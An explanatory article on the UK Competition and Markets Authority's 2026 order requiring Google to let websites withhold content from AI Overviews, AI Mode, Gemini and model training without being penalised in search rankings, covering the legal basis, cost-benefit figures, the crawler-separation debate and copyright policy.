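# The UK order that lets websites opt out of Google's AI search features

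## Google's AI answers and the order of June 2026

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, ordered Google to let any website keep its content out of the AI-written answers in Google Search, and forbade Google to penalise sites in the ordinary results for doing so. Most of the order came into force on 3 December 2026. The answers come mainly from AI Overviews, which are summaries shown with search results, usually at the top, and AI Mode, a conversational version of Search that replies in AI-written text with links. The order covers these and all other generative AI inside Search (together, the "AI search features"), as well as Google's AI products outside Search, such as the Gemini assistant. It defines a "publisher" as any party that makes content available on the web, so a plumber with a website has the same rights as a national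 newspaper.

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a blog post from the day of the order, reports over 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews and over one billion monthly users for AI Mode. These are Google's own worldwide counts of users, not searches, and don't include a separate figure for the UK. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), AI Overviews appear on only a minority of queries.

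### How a page reaches the search results

Google Search runs in three stages. First, a program called a crawler follows links and downloads the pages it finds; Google's main crawler is Googlebot. Second, Google analyses the downloaded text and stores it in a database called an index. Third, when somebody types a query, ranking systems choose pages from the index and put them in order. An ordinary result shows a title, a link and usually a snippet, a line or two of text that helps the searcher decide whether to click.

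A hypothetical gardening site has a page on clearing weeds from a lawn without weedkiller. Googlebot downloads the page, Google indexes it, and it ranks fourth in a search for "remove weeds without chemicals". The searcher reads the snippet and clicks through to the site, where the owner shows adverts or sells grass seed. Google pays nothing for its copy of the page, but the owner lets Googlebot download it because search brings visitors to the site.

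### Grounding, training and fine-tuning

An AI Overview draws on the same index. According to Google's guide for site owners, the AI model first turns the searcher's question into several related queries, a step called query fan-out. In Google's example, when somebody asks how to fix a weedy lawn, the model might also search for herbicides, ways to prevent weeds, and "remove weeds without chemicals", the query that brought up our gardening page. The ordinary ranking systems then fetch pages for these queries, Google's systems pick out the relevant information, and the model writes an answer with links to pages that support it. Fetching web pages when someone asks a question, and using them to write or check the answer, is called grounding.

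Our gardening page could therefore feed an answer to a question it would never have ranked for, because it matched one of the extra queries. Google may also fetch the page and then drop it. In its formal response to the CMA, Google gave the example of a question about the population of London, which may bring back material on London in Canada that the model discards once it has identified which city the searcher meant. *The publisher conduct requirement*, the CMA's one-page guide for publishers, defines grounding as "formulating and fact checking" responses, so a page counts even if Google consults it only to check a sentence.

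Training happens long before anyone asks about weeds. A language model learns by processing an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. If the gardening page is in the training material, it changes those numbers very slightly, as do billions of other pages. Google does not look the page up again when the model answers, and the model has no link back to it. The site gets no visit or credit from this use, and its owner would find the use very hard to detect.

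Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular job. Google could, for example, pair the gardening page with a searcher's question and a good short answer, and use many such sets to teach a model to condense instructions. Google has argued that this teaches a model how to process information, not which current information to display, so it doesn't create a substitute for visiting the site. Press Gazette's *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google in UK* reports both that argument and the reply from Guardian Media Group, which said it "demonstrates the clear value of publisher content at every stage". The two positions are compatible, because fine-tuning on the gardening page probably takes few visits from the site directly but still helps Google build the product that answers the question in the site's place.

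Google said in the same exchange that it grounds answers, even though the model has already learned from the web, because a model relying on its training alone would be static, often out of date and prone to hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false. For example, a model that finished its training in spring would have no information about a weedkiller banned in summer unless grounding supplied a current page.

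Once a site owner opts a page out of grounding, Google's new AI answers no longer draw on it, but opting out of training does not undo training that has already happened. Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld content out of future fine-tuning but could not feasibly remove what its models had already absorbed. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the regulator's published account of how it reads the order, Google does not have to remove it. The notes also count fine-tuning as a kind of training, so a publisher cannot expect to allow one and refuse the other.

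Google told the CMA that the models it fine-tunes for AI answers also help to rank ordinary search results, and that a site which withheld its content from them might rank worse because its systems would be less able to interpret the site. The CMA accepted that there is some risk of this but thought Google could mitigate it.

### What a site could refuse before June 2026

Googlebot collected pages for ordinary search results, AI search features, the Gemini assistant and the development of the models behind them. Publishers could not allow it to crawl for one purpose and block it for another. Blocking it entirely meant losing traffic from Google, which had more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, according to the CMA. The regulator analysed data from 13 news and press publishers and found that Google Search and Google's Discover feed of suggested articles together supplied 37% of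 their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. The sample was small and limited to news and press publishers, and other kinds of website may depend on Google more or less than they do. The CMA concluded that publishers had "no realistic option" but to allow the crawling. It added that this gave Google material for its AI answers on terms its competitors could not match.

Publishers already had a few controls besides blocking Googlebot, and all of them still exist. The bluntest is noindex, an instruction that keeps a page out of Google's index. Google can't ground an AI answer in a page outside its index, but the page also disappears from ordinary search results, so few site owners would use noindex just to avoid an AI summary.

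With the nosnippet control, a page keeps its ordinary listing but loses the descriptive text beneath the title, and Google does not use the page as direct input for AI Overviews or AI Mode. Under *AI features and your website*, Google's guide in use before the order, a page could serve as a supporting link if Google had indexed it and could show it with a snippet. There were no further technical requirements, so removing the snippet made the page ineligible. Websites could therefore opt out of AI Overviews before June 2026, and the dispute was about what they lost in ordinary search results by doing so.

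A publisher that used nosnippet to keep its content out of Google's AI answers would probably lose a lot of search traffic, although the best-known figure is old. The CMA relied on a study that Google published in February 2019, in which traffic to publishers fell by 45% when Google showed less detail about their content. The study predates AI Overviews by years, and the reduced display only roughly matches what nosnippet produces. Google also released the figure while it was campaigning over European copyright law, when a large loss suited its case. Still, Google could not easily dismiss its own result in 2026, and a bare title gives a searcher little reason to click. The CMA thought nosnippet was likely to hurt a page's ranking too. A publisher could instead cap the length of the snippet, as Google pointed out in evidence to Parliament, but that also limited the text available for ordinary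 results.

Google-Extended is an instruction that a site puts in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may do. Google told Parliament that using it affects neither a site's inclusion in Search nor its ranking there. But it did not apply to AI Overviews or AI Mode. It kept a site's content from being used to train future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and for Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers, and from being used for grounding in those products. The CMA also found that publishers could not tell whether it covered other AI-generated content outside Search. Because it works through robots.txt, it gives site owners less precise control than nosnippet or noindex, which they can apply to a single page.

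The gardening site could opt out of the Gemini assistant without giving anything up, but to opt out of AI Overviews it had to accept a bare listing or none. Its owner could not easily work out whether opting out was worthwhile, because Google did not report how often a site's pages appeared in AI Overviews. The owner might have counted the appearances by copying search results automatically, but Google's terms of service forbid this. Google's own randomised experiment found that publishers received fewer clicks when an AI Overview appeared, but the CMA removed the size of the drop from the published document.

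Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block only the AI crawler. Google called this an extreme remedy that might double the crawling load on sites that wanted to appear in both. The CMA considered separate crawlers and better controls about equally effective, and chose controls because they were more proportionate.

### From designation to deadline

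The CMA could intervene because it had already designated Google as having strategic market status in general search. This is a formal finding that a firm has entrenched power and strategic importance, and it allows the CMA to set rules for that firm. The order came about eight months after the designation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | The CMA designates Google as having strategic market status in general search |
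| 28 January 2026 | The CMA opens its consultation on a draft of the order |
| 18 March 2026 | Google publishes its response and announces that it is developing an opt-out |
| 3 June 2026 | The CMA imposes the order; Google begins testing a new setting with some UK site owners |
| 31 August 2026 | Google extends the setting worldwide |
| 3 December 2026 | The order comes into force, except for the page-level control |
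| 3 March 2027 | The page-level control is due |

Google began work on an opt-out before the order bound it. On the day the consultation opened, Google wrote in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring" a specific opt-out, and warned that new controls must not leave people with a fragmented or confusing Search. By March it was developing one, according to the public response from Google (2026). It is hard to say how much of this Google would have done unprompted. It had offered publishers controls for years, but both announcements were replies to the CMA, and none of the controls it had released before the consultation let a site leave AI Overviews and keep its snippets.

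The January draft of the order gave publishers no control over the training or fine-tuning of models for AI search features, and Google wanted to keep it that way. Publishers objected that if they withdrew from grounding, Google could rely on fine-tuning instead. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA agreed with the publishers and added training, including fine-tuning, to the order.

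One date in the table differs from many press reports, which gave Google nine months, until March 2027, to do everything. They may have taken the figure from the CMA's press release of 3 June, in which the regulator wrote that Google would have "nine months to implement all changes". That is correct as an outer limit. But under the legal text, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, every duty took effect after six months except the duty to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in AI search features. Google had told the CMA that this part needed more engineering work, and the CMA allowed it three more months. Since 3 December 2026, Google has had to offer control over whole directories of a site, provide figures on impressions and clicks, follow the rules on crediting sources and avoid penalising sites that opt out.

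## The legal basis of the order

The CMA made the order under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which set up a separate regime for a small number of very powerful technology firms. The CMA must first designate a firm as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity. It can then impose a conduct requirement, which is a binding rule on how the firm behaves. The rule must serve at least one of three statutory objectives, and every duty in it must be one of the permitted types. The CMA must also consider the likely benefits to consumers, consult the public and conclude that the rule is proportionate. It does not have to show that the firm has done anything wrong, and it made no such finding against Google.

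### Why the CMA designated Google

The main test, in section 2 of the Act, requires the firm to have both substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity linked to the UK and a position of strategic significance in that activity. Section 7 adds a turnover condition, which keeps small firms out of the regime.

The CMA investigated for nine months, sought information from 80 market participants, and published its findings in *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025). Bing, Google's largest traditional rival, had less than 5% of UK queries, and no traditional rival had grown materially relative to Google for at least fifteen years. The CMA attributed this partly to Google's distribution agreements, which make it hard for other search engines to reach users, and partly to Google's data and scale in advertising. Google also owns Android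 and Chrome, through which many people reach a search engine.

The CMA had to look at least five years ahead, and it decided that Google's power in search was entrenched despite competition from AI assistants. OpenAI's ChatGPT received between one and two billion queries in the UK in June 2025, but people used assistants for many things besides search, so the CMA counted only the queries for which an assistant used search technology to look something up. Even with those included, Google's share of UK queries stayed above 90%. Google could also defend its position by adding AI answers to a search engine that people already used, as it had done with AI Overviews. The CMA admitted that it was uncertain how the use of assistants would develop, so entrenchment is probably the finding that a future review is most likely to revisit.

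Google's strategic significance was easier to establish. Google Search received five to ten queries a day per person in the UK, and more than 200,000 businesses there spent over £10 billion on its search advertising in 2024.

A designation covers a particular activity, not the whole company. Google's covers general search and the advertising shown to people who use it, including AI Overviews, AI Mode, the Discover feed and the "Top Stories" box. The CMA dı not include the Gemini assistant because it found mixed evidence on whether people used it as a search engine and thought the market for assistants was too new and changeable. It could add Gemini later, after another public consultation.

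The order nevertheless covers Gemini, because it governs content that Google collects with its search crawler, wherever in the company that content ends up. The CMA was concerned that Google could use its position in search to gain an advantage over other AI companies.

### Fitting the duties to the Act

The CMA relied on two of the three statutory objectives. The first, fair dealing, means that a firm treats its users fairly and lets them deal with it on reasonable terms. The second, trust and transparency, means that users have the information they need to understand the service and decide whether and how to use it.

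Both objectives protect "users" of Google Search, and that term includes websites. As the CMA explained in January, the Act defines using a service to include interacting with it in any way, directly or indirectly. The owner of the gardening site in our earlier example is therefore a user even if she never searches for anything.

Section 20, in Part 1 of the Act, lists the permitted types of requirement. Section 20(2) covers what the CMA may oblige a firm to do, and section 20(3) covers what it may prevent a firm from doing. According to the CMA's notice, the order uses three of these types.

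| Part of the order | Permitted type | What the type covers |
|---|---|---|
| Controls over training and grounding, including for directories and pages; no getting round an opt-out; no penalties for using one (paragraphs 3 to 5 and 9) | Section 20(3)(d) | Preventing a firm from requiring or incentivising users to take one product alongside another |
| Published information on how Google uses content and what the controls do (paragraph 6) | Sections 20(2)(c) and 20(2)(e) | Giving users clear and accurate information; presenting options so that users can make informed decisions in their own interests |
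| Figures on how searchers engage with a site's content in AI search features (paragraph 7) | Section 20(2)(c) | Giving users clear and accurate information |
| Crediting sources in AI answers and explaining how Google does it (paragraph 8) | Section 20(2)(c) | Giving users clear and accurate information |

Section 20(3)(d) is in effect a rule against bundling. A typical case would be an app store owner that makes developers use its payment service too. The CMA saw a similar tie between Google's ordinary search results and its AI answers, since a site that wanted a normal listing had to supply content for the AI answers. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the provision also covers a firm that ties one part of its designated activity to another, so it can apply even if AI Overviews are part of Google Search rather than a separate product.

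The duty to credit sources fits section 20(2)(c) less closely. In its notice, the CMA describes that provision as a duty to inform publishers about how Google uses and attributes their content. But paragraph 8 also requires Google to give searchers a clear way to reach the source, which concerns how the results page looks. Searchers are also users, so the duty can perhaps be based on the information they receive.

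The list in section 20 also includes an obligation to trade on fair and reasonable terms. The CMA did not use it here, and the order contains no duty to pay publishers. Under section 20(4) of the Act, ministers can change the list by regulations, but Parliament has to approve them.

The order was the first conduct requirement the CMA imposed on Google. It lasts until 10 October 2030, when Google's designation is due to end, unless the CMA changes or revokes the order sooner. If the CMA designates Google again, it can carry the order over.

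### Whether the benefits justify the cost

The order protects website owners, but the Act requires the CMA to have particular regard to consumers. The CMA expected consumers to benefit because publishers who earn more can produce better material, because readers can check an AI answer more easily when it credits its sources, and because fairer competition should improve AI products generally.

The CMA then had to decide whether the order was proportionate. Under its guidance, a rule must achieve its aim, be no more onerous than necessary, and be the least onerous of any equally effective options. Its disadvantages must also not be disproportionate to its aim. The CMA published a cost-benefit estimate for this last test with its January draft. Each of the estimate's two parts assumes that the order would preserve 0.2% of something valuable.

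The first part concerns publishers' income. The CMA estimated that advertisers spend about £2.6 billion a year on display adverts across UK websites outside the big platforms, and that publishers receive around 65% of it, or £1.7 billion. It assumed that subscriptions and other sources bring in the same amount, for a total of roughly £3.5 billion. A second method started from the £592 million that UK news publishers earned from digital advertising in 2023. The CMA again doubled the figure to allow for other income, then scaled it up on the assumption that news makes up about 13% of the relevant content people consume, to get as much as £9 billion. Preserving 0.2% of publishers' income would be worth between £6 million and £17 million a year, after discounting because the money arrives in the future.

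The second and much larger part is consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. A 2014 study by Smaranda Pantea and Bertin Martens estimated the UK's consumer surplus from online content at £33 billion to £121 billion a year. The CMA kept about 29% of this, the share of online time people spend outside the twelve largest platforms, and adjusted it for inflation. Preserving 0.2% of the result would be worth £26 million to £94 million a year.

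| Per year | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Income preserved for publishers | £6 million | £17 million |
| Value preserved for consumers | £26 million | £94 million |
| Total benefit | £32 million | £111 million |
| Direct cost to Google | – | up to £40 million |

Most of the cost comes from building the new control. Google estimated that the information duties would cost no more than £3.5 million a year. The CMA treated £40 million as an upper bound and expected the true figure to be a good deal lower.

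At the bottom of the range, the order could cost more than it is worth. The comparison also slightly favours the order, because the CMA averaged the benefits over four years and the costs over five. Averaging both over five years reduces the benefits to roughly £26 million to £89 million. The CMA acknowledged the mismatch in a footnote and said the cost would still be below the middle of the range. On these figures, the order's benefits would cover its cost if it preserved between 0.1% and 0.3% of publishers' income and of the value that readers get from the web.

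Nobody knows whether it will do that. The 0.2% is an assumption that the CMA called illustrative, and the CMA redacted the figures that would show how many AI Overviews it corresponds to. Publishers' income is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because income is not profit and some of what one site keeps may be income that another loses. On the other hand, the CMA left out several benefits that it could not easily price, including the value to society of well-informed citizens, stronger competition in AI and any new payments from Google to publishers.

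It also left out the possible cost of many good sites opting out, which might make AI answers worse and people spend longer searching. The CMA noted that even a few extra seconds on the affected searches could cost UK users millions of pounds a year in lost time. It thought the risk was small because Google could often find substitutes in its large index and could pay important publishers to stay.

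Google objected that the CMA had overstated the benefits, and disputed how the regulator had calculated the share of news publishers' traffic that comes from Google. The CMA replied in June that any error was smaller than the benefits it had left unquantified, and that it did not need to gather more evidence. It also reported that a couple of respondents thought the estimate of the benefits was too low because it counted too few of the businesses that would gain.

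The traffic share matters less to the estimate than Google implies in its objection. The CMA used it to work out how much traffic publishers would have to preserve, not to calculate the sums in pounds. If Google Search without Discover supplies 28% of their visits, as the CMA found, then preserving 0.2% of their income means preserving about 0.7% of their visits from Google. If the true share were half as large, they would have to preserve about 1.4%. The benefits in the table would stay the same but be harder to achieve.

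The CMA's reply is still weak, since it cites unquantified benefits in response to a complaint about a figure. The low cost of the order is a better argument. In June the CMA observed that Google was already developing an opt-out, which suggested that the work was not very burdensome. The CMA did not re-estimate the totals, although it had by then added control over training for AI search features. It expected this addition to cost little, and Google had told the CMA that it did not expect to have to build another control.

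### Why the CMA rejected separate crawlers

The main alternative, which many publishers wanted, was separate crawlers for search and AI. In one version, which the CMA described in January, Google would run one crawler for the search index, another for training and fine-tuning, and a third for grounding. A site that blocked the last two would not have to rely on Google to apply a setting correctly after crawling the page.

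The BBC, DMG Media (which publishes the Daily Mail) and Cloudflare (which delivers and protects websites) supported separate crawlers. All three told the CMA that separate crawlers would give publishers useful data that a control inside Google's systems would not. A site's server records every visit from a crawler, so its owner could see how often Google fetched a page and for what purpose. The BBC and DMG Media also argued that a control would do little to convince publishers that Google was respecting their choices. Cloudflare thought controls were more complicated than separate crawlers, and DMG Media said controls would not work well with outside tools or with marketplaces where publishers could sell access to their content.

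Publishers did not accept that crawler separation would be expensive. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said that separation would not materially increase the load on their servers. Both doubted Google's cost figures, partly because Google already runs several crawlers. The Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI also run separate crawlers. Microsoft, which competes with Google through Bing, nonetheless told the CMA that forcing separation on Google would be disproportionate.

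In its submissions for the January consultation, Google estimated its direct costs at more than £150 million a year for a second index, the systems to feed it and the extra crawling. It expected additional costs from retraining its AI models using only pages from the new crawler, and cited estimates that training a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also predicted that websites and their hosting companies would face costs of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Google had an obvious interest in giving high figures, and it warned the CMA to treat them as "directional only".

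In its own rough checks, the CMA assumed that a separate AI crawler would add 30% to Google's crawling, because OpenAI's crawlers were running at about 30% of the scale of Googlebot in July 2025. It estimated that this would cost websites and their hosts at least £25 million to £50 million a year in data transfer alone. That is far below Google's figure, but the top of the range is above the upper bound for the cost of the whole order. The CMA thought that Google would also pay tens of millions of pounds a year for the extra electricity.

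Cloudflare had argued that the load on websites would fall if their owners blocked the AI crawler. That would be true for a site that wanted to leave AI answers, but a site that wanted to appear in both search results and AI answers would be visited by two crawlers instead of one. The extra load on each site would be small, but it would add up across an index of hundreds of billions of pages. The CMA replied that Google's other existing crawlers were too small to be a useful comparison. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and Google's image crawler for 3.3%.

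The CMA also disagreed that separation would make Google easier to trust. Google would still have to download a page with its search crawler to list it, and someone would still have to check that Google did not use the copy in an AI product. Either remedy therefore depends on someone inspecting Google's systems. This seems the stronger half of the CMA's reasoning.

The publishers' point about data is harder to dismiss, because site owners can check their server logs without Google's help. The CMA replied only that publishers did not need this data to make an informed choice. Some supporters of separation, including Cloudflare and the European Publishers Council, accepted that well-designed controls could still help.

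Since the CMA may choose only the least onerous of equally effective options, the difference in cost decided the matter.

### Consent and copyright

The order lets Google keep using a site's content until the owner opts out. DMG Media, the Music Publishers Association and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web wanted an opt-in system instead, in which Google would first need a publisher's explicit consent. Movement for an Open Web and Corint Media also argued that publishers had let Google crawl their copyrighted work only to display and link to it in search results, and that AI answers went beyond this purpose.

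In a joint response, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen said they thought any opt-out would fail and proposed compulsory licensing instead. They pointed to the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which gave publishers a right to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. They said Google's much stronger bargaining position had undermined that right.

Google, by contrast, told the CMA that parts of the order could interfere with the government's work on copyright and "place Google under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". It feared, for example, that it would have to publish exhaustive details of how it uses content to train and ground its AI, when other companies would not. The International Centre for Law and Economics, a research organisation, similarly warned that Google would need effective consent for grounding, while other AI developers would be subject only to ordinary copyright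 law.

The CMA gave both sides much the same answer. It said that the order deals with problems arising from Google's power in search, and that the duty to provide controls does not depend on copyright policy. It promised to keep the order under review so that the order and copyright policy would not produce inconsistent results. The CMA decided that an opt-out was enough to achieve its own, narrower aim and left the wider question of consent to the government, so its answer does not address the merits of the case for opt-in.

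Google is right that the order treats it differently from its rivals, because the Act lets the CMA impose conduct requirements only on firms it has designated. The CMA justifies the difference by arguing that Google started with an advantage, since publishers could not realistically block its crawler. The CMA did make some concessions. Google may withhold commercial information if disclosing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, and the CMA dropped a proposal that Google publish figures on the factual accuracy of its AI answers, partly because no competitor would have to do the same.

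The order does not mention copyright. Not using the controls therefore does not appear to grant Google a licence or give up a site owner's copyright claim, but the order does not help with such a claim either.

### Where UK copyright policy stands

The government consulted on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sets out the four options:

- Option 0 would leave the law alone, including its existing exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material.
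- Option 1 would strengthen copyright by requiring a licence in all circumstances.
- Option 2 would create a broad exception for data mining, with no opt-out for rights holders.
- Option 3 would create a broad exception but let rights holders reserve their rights, with supporting measures on transparency.

The UK government at first preferred Option 3, which would have made opt-out the general rule for AI training. It dropped that preference in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, and endorsed none of the other options. According to DLA Piper, it cited a lack of evidence and the different directions other countries were taking. There is now no proposal for a copyright exception for AI training.

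The existing law therefore continues to apply. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that anyone who copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial AI model still needs a licence. In principle this is stricter than the CMA's order, because it requires permission in advance. But it covers only copying that takes place in the UK, whereas the order covers AI output shown to people in the UK. Publishers also have to enforce their copyright themselves, usually without knowing what a model was trained on.

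According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the government promised further work on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance), the labelling of AI content, support for independent creatives, and creator control and transparency. The last is closest to the subject of the CMA's order. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. In its response on 27 August 2026, the government did not offer such a duty but said it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review of creator control it had announced in March.

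By October it was unclear which government department led on AI and copyright after a reorganisation. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee for culture and media, wrote to a minister on 13 October to ask. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would publish its review of creator control and open its consultation on digital replicas, which it had planned for the summer. She requested answers by 30 October.

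The courts may settle some of these questions first. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but the High Court did not find the company liable for infringing Getty's copyright in the UK. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, but the appeal will leave parts of the law unresolved, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

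## The duty to let sites withhold content without penalty

Since 3 December 2026, the order has required Google to respect a site's refusal, although the copyright questions remain open. Paragraph 3 requires Google to provide "effective controls" that let publishers withhold their content from Google's generative AI, and paragraph 4 specifies how precise one of these controls must be. Paragraph 5 requires Google to keep the controls up to date and forbids it from bypassing them. Paragraph 9 forbids Google from penalising sites for using them.

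The duty applies to content that Googlebot, or any other Google crawler doing the same job, collects from the open web for Search. Google therefore can't avoid the duty by using a crawler with a different name. The duty doesn't cover material that a publisher supplies directly, for example under a licence.

### What a site can withhold

The order treats training and grounding separately, and does the same for AI search features and Google's AI products outside Search.

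| | AI search features | Google's AI outside Search, such as Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including fine-tuning | Google must offer a control; the order sets no level | Google must offer a control; the order sets no level |
| Grounding | Google must offer a control for directories, and so for whole sites, since 3 December 2026, and for single pages from 3 March 2027 | Google must offer a control; the order sets no level |

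A directory is a folder within a site, such as one that holds all of a newspaper's recipes. The order doesn't mention whole sites, because the CMA expected directory-level control to let owners opt out an entire site easily. Owners can also use it to withhold one genre, or articles behind a paywall. Page-level control is for owners whose folders don't match what they want to withhold. A publisher might, for example, withdraw only the pages where an inaccurate AI summary would most harm its reputation.

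Under the CMA's interpretative notes, Google should rely on Google-Extended to control three of the four uses and on a new, separate control for grounding in AI search features. If the owner of our gardening site uses only the new control, Google must stop grounding AI Overviews in her pages but may still train the models behind them on her work. If she uses only Google-Extended, Google can't train on her pages or ground Gemini's answers in them, but they can still appear in AI Overviews. She needs both controls to withhold everything. She can't refuse training and stay in Gemini's answers, because Google-Extended blocks the two together.

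The CMA decided in January not to require a page-level version of Google-Extended, because rebuilding the control would be more burdensome and the benefits smaller. Publishers depend less on Gemini than on Search, so they lose less if they have to withdraw more pages than they would like.

Google must also extend the controls to new AI products. The January draft applied this duty when Google released a product, but the final notes also apply it during development, because training starts before launch. The CMA expects Google to define the scope by what a product does, not by its name. A service should be covered if it uses content from Search to produce a substantial amount of AI output in response to queries. Google supported this approach, arguing that a list of products would soon be out of date.

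### Page-level control

The January draft provided for control over directories and pages only in the interpretative notes, and Google may depart from those notes if it can show that it complies in another way. In June the CMA moved both kinds of control into the binding text, which also allowed it to set a later date for page-level control.

Google had opposed page-level control. It told the CMA that it would have to constantly re-crawl pages, at a cost to itself and publishers, and that search would become fragmented and inconsistent for users. It also said that withdrawing individual pages might not fix systematic errors in AI answers. The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence of a need for extra crawling and that Google already offered similarly precise controls elsewhere. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, a trade body, suggested a tag in the page's code, like the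 ones Google already recognises.

The CMA seems right about crawling. Google already has to revisit a page before it can act on a new noindex tag, so the problem isn't unique to this control. Google later confirmed that page-level control was feasible but warned that the work could harm both itself and publishers if the industry settled on a different standard.

The page-level duty may change before the order expires in 2030. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on how websites should express their preferences about AI. The CMA added a note in June saying that if another standard emerges, it will consider whether paragraph 4 is still appropriate.

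The order also sets no fixed deadline for the controls to take effect. Several publishers and trade bodies wanted controls that could be automated, worked with other systems or took effect quickly. Google said that requiring these qualities would be disproportionate. The CMA required only that publishers be able to withhold content "effectively and efficiently", and promised to discuss the design with Google. A very slow control would presumably not be efficient. In January the CMA had also suggested a way to block a single page quickly through Search Console if an AI answer misrepresented it, but it did not include this in the order.

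### Training and fine-tuning

The CMA's largest addition after January was control over training for AI search features. The CMA wanted this to give publishers more bargaining power and to stop Google from falling back on fine-tuning.

Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) repeated the company's warning that such a control could harm a site's ranking. Google had earlier told the CMA that the distinction between "generative" and "ranking" models was a false dichotomy, and that it might have to maintain duplicate models to preserve that distinction. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group disagreed, saying the two kinds of system were already distinct. The CMA concluded that the benefits of the control exceeded its costs, even allowing for the risk to rankings.

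Google's later assurance that it could keep withheld content out of fine-tuning covered only models used exclusively to write answers in AI search features. The order also covers models that Google uses both to write these answers and for other purposes. A model that writes AI Overviews and helps to rank ordinary results, for example, would fall under the order but outside Google's assurance. The CMA redacted parts of its discussion of Google's models, so outsiders can't tell whether any such model exists. Google has argued that models can gain uses beyond their original purpose, which suggests that the question will come up.

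Google objected to splitting Google-Extended into one control for training and another for grounding, an idea the CMA had only raised for comment. Google called this "a free-rider's charter" because publishers could stay in AI answers to get traffic while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. It also said that it would have to change Google-Extended worldwide and rework its infrastructure.

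The CMA kept the single control but did not adopt the free-riding argument. It said it had kept the control because it had seen no evidence that a split was needed to address its concerns about AI competition and the unclear scope of Google-Extended. The final order allows the combination Google complained of within Search. The gardening site can refuse training through Google-Extended and still receive visits from AI Overviews.

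### What the opt-out does not cover

Google does not have to remove content from AI search models that have already been trained on it, so opting out of training is more useful the earlier a site does it. The CMA does not address cases where Google builds a new model by training an old one further. The new model could retain some of what the old one learned from a site that has since opted out.

The order does not require Google to offer separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. DMG Media and the Professional Publishers Association worried that publishers would feel they had to appear in AI Overviews, because these are prominent on the results page, and would then have to supply content to AI Mode too. Google said that Search is an integrated product and that the two features increasingly work as one experience. The CMA accepted that separate switches could be effective but thought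 they might be more onerous for Google and make the controls too complicated for publishers. The point about complexity is not very convincing, since Google could offer one simple setting, with more detailed controls for publishers that want them.

Paragraph 5 forbids Google from trying to get around an opt-out by acquiring the same content from another source. For example, Google should not "knowingly" pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out. The CMA added the word "knowingly" after January, and it may excuse Google if a supplier crawls such a site without Google's knowledge.

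An exception also lets Google obtain opted-out content from open-source datasets, which anyone may use, if the content was acquired legally. The Financial Times, the European Publishers Council and many others objected that this could let Google ignore their choices, and several pointed to Google's use of datasets whose legality was unclear or disputed.

The CMA answered that paragraph 5 already prevents Google from undermining the controls. This is circular, because the publishers were complaining about an exception to paragraph 5. The CMA also said that these datasets are open to anyone. This is a better argument, since the order is meant to stop Google from exploiting its position in search, and a dataset that its rivals can also use gives it no special advantage. But the CMA does not explain who should check that a dataset is lawful, or under which country's law.

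If someone has lawfully copied the gardening page into such a dataset, Google can train a model on that copy even after the owner opts out. The exception probably matters less for grounding, because an old copy is a poor source for a current answer.

Copies on other websites may be a more common problem. Suppose the owner lets a magazine republish her page and the magazine stays in AI search features. Neither the order nor the notes cover this case, but Google would probably be free to ground an answer in the magazine's version, which it found through ordinary crawling. Publishers that syndicate their work may therefore need to address AI use in their contracts.

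### The ban on penalties

Under paragraph 9, Google must not seek to prevent publishers from using the controls or penalise them for doing so. For example, it must not downrank their content or otherwise disadvantage them relative to sites that do not opt out. The ban applies to general search outside the AI search features.

According to the CMA's notes, Google would be unlikely to comply if it kept or introduced a ranking signal intended to push sites down for opting out. It would also be unlikely to comply if it made adverse changes intended to display their content differently for that reason, including changes designed to reduce clicks. An opted-out page should therefore keep its snippet, which is the main practical difference from using nosnippet.

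Google may still promote the benefits of staying in AI answers. It may also negotiate agreements with publishers about how they use the controls, so offering a publisher money to stay in would not in itself breach the ban.

The final ban is broader than the January draft in most respects. The draft prohibited only certain ranking signals and differences in display, whereas paragraph 9 covers any penalty. Paragraph 9 also applies outside the UK, unlike the other duties, which cover only AI output shown to people in the UK. The CMA gave it this wider reach because it recognised that publishers might fear being downranked abroad if they opted out in the UK.

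However, the CMA weakened the rule on how Google displays content. The draft prohibited Google from making content look different in ordinary results depending on whether a site had opted out, whatever the reason. The draft notes extended this to any change in presentation that could reduce clicks. The final notes cover only changes intended to reduce clicks.

The emphasis on purpose leaves a gap, because the CMA accepts that Google may not be able to control for every "second order" effect of an opt-out on its ranking systems. One such effect is the drop in ranking that Google warned sites might suffer if they refuse fine-tuning. Another could be that a site that opts out of AI answers becomes less well known, attracts fewer links and slips down the results, without anyone at Google intending it.

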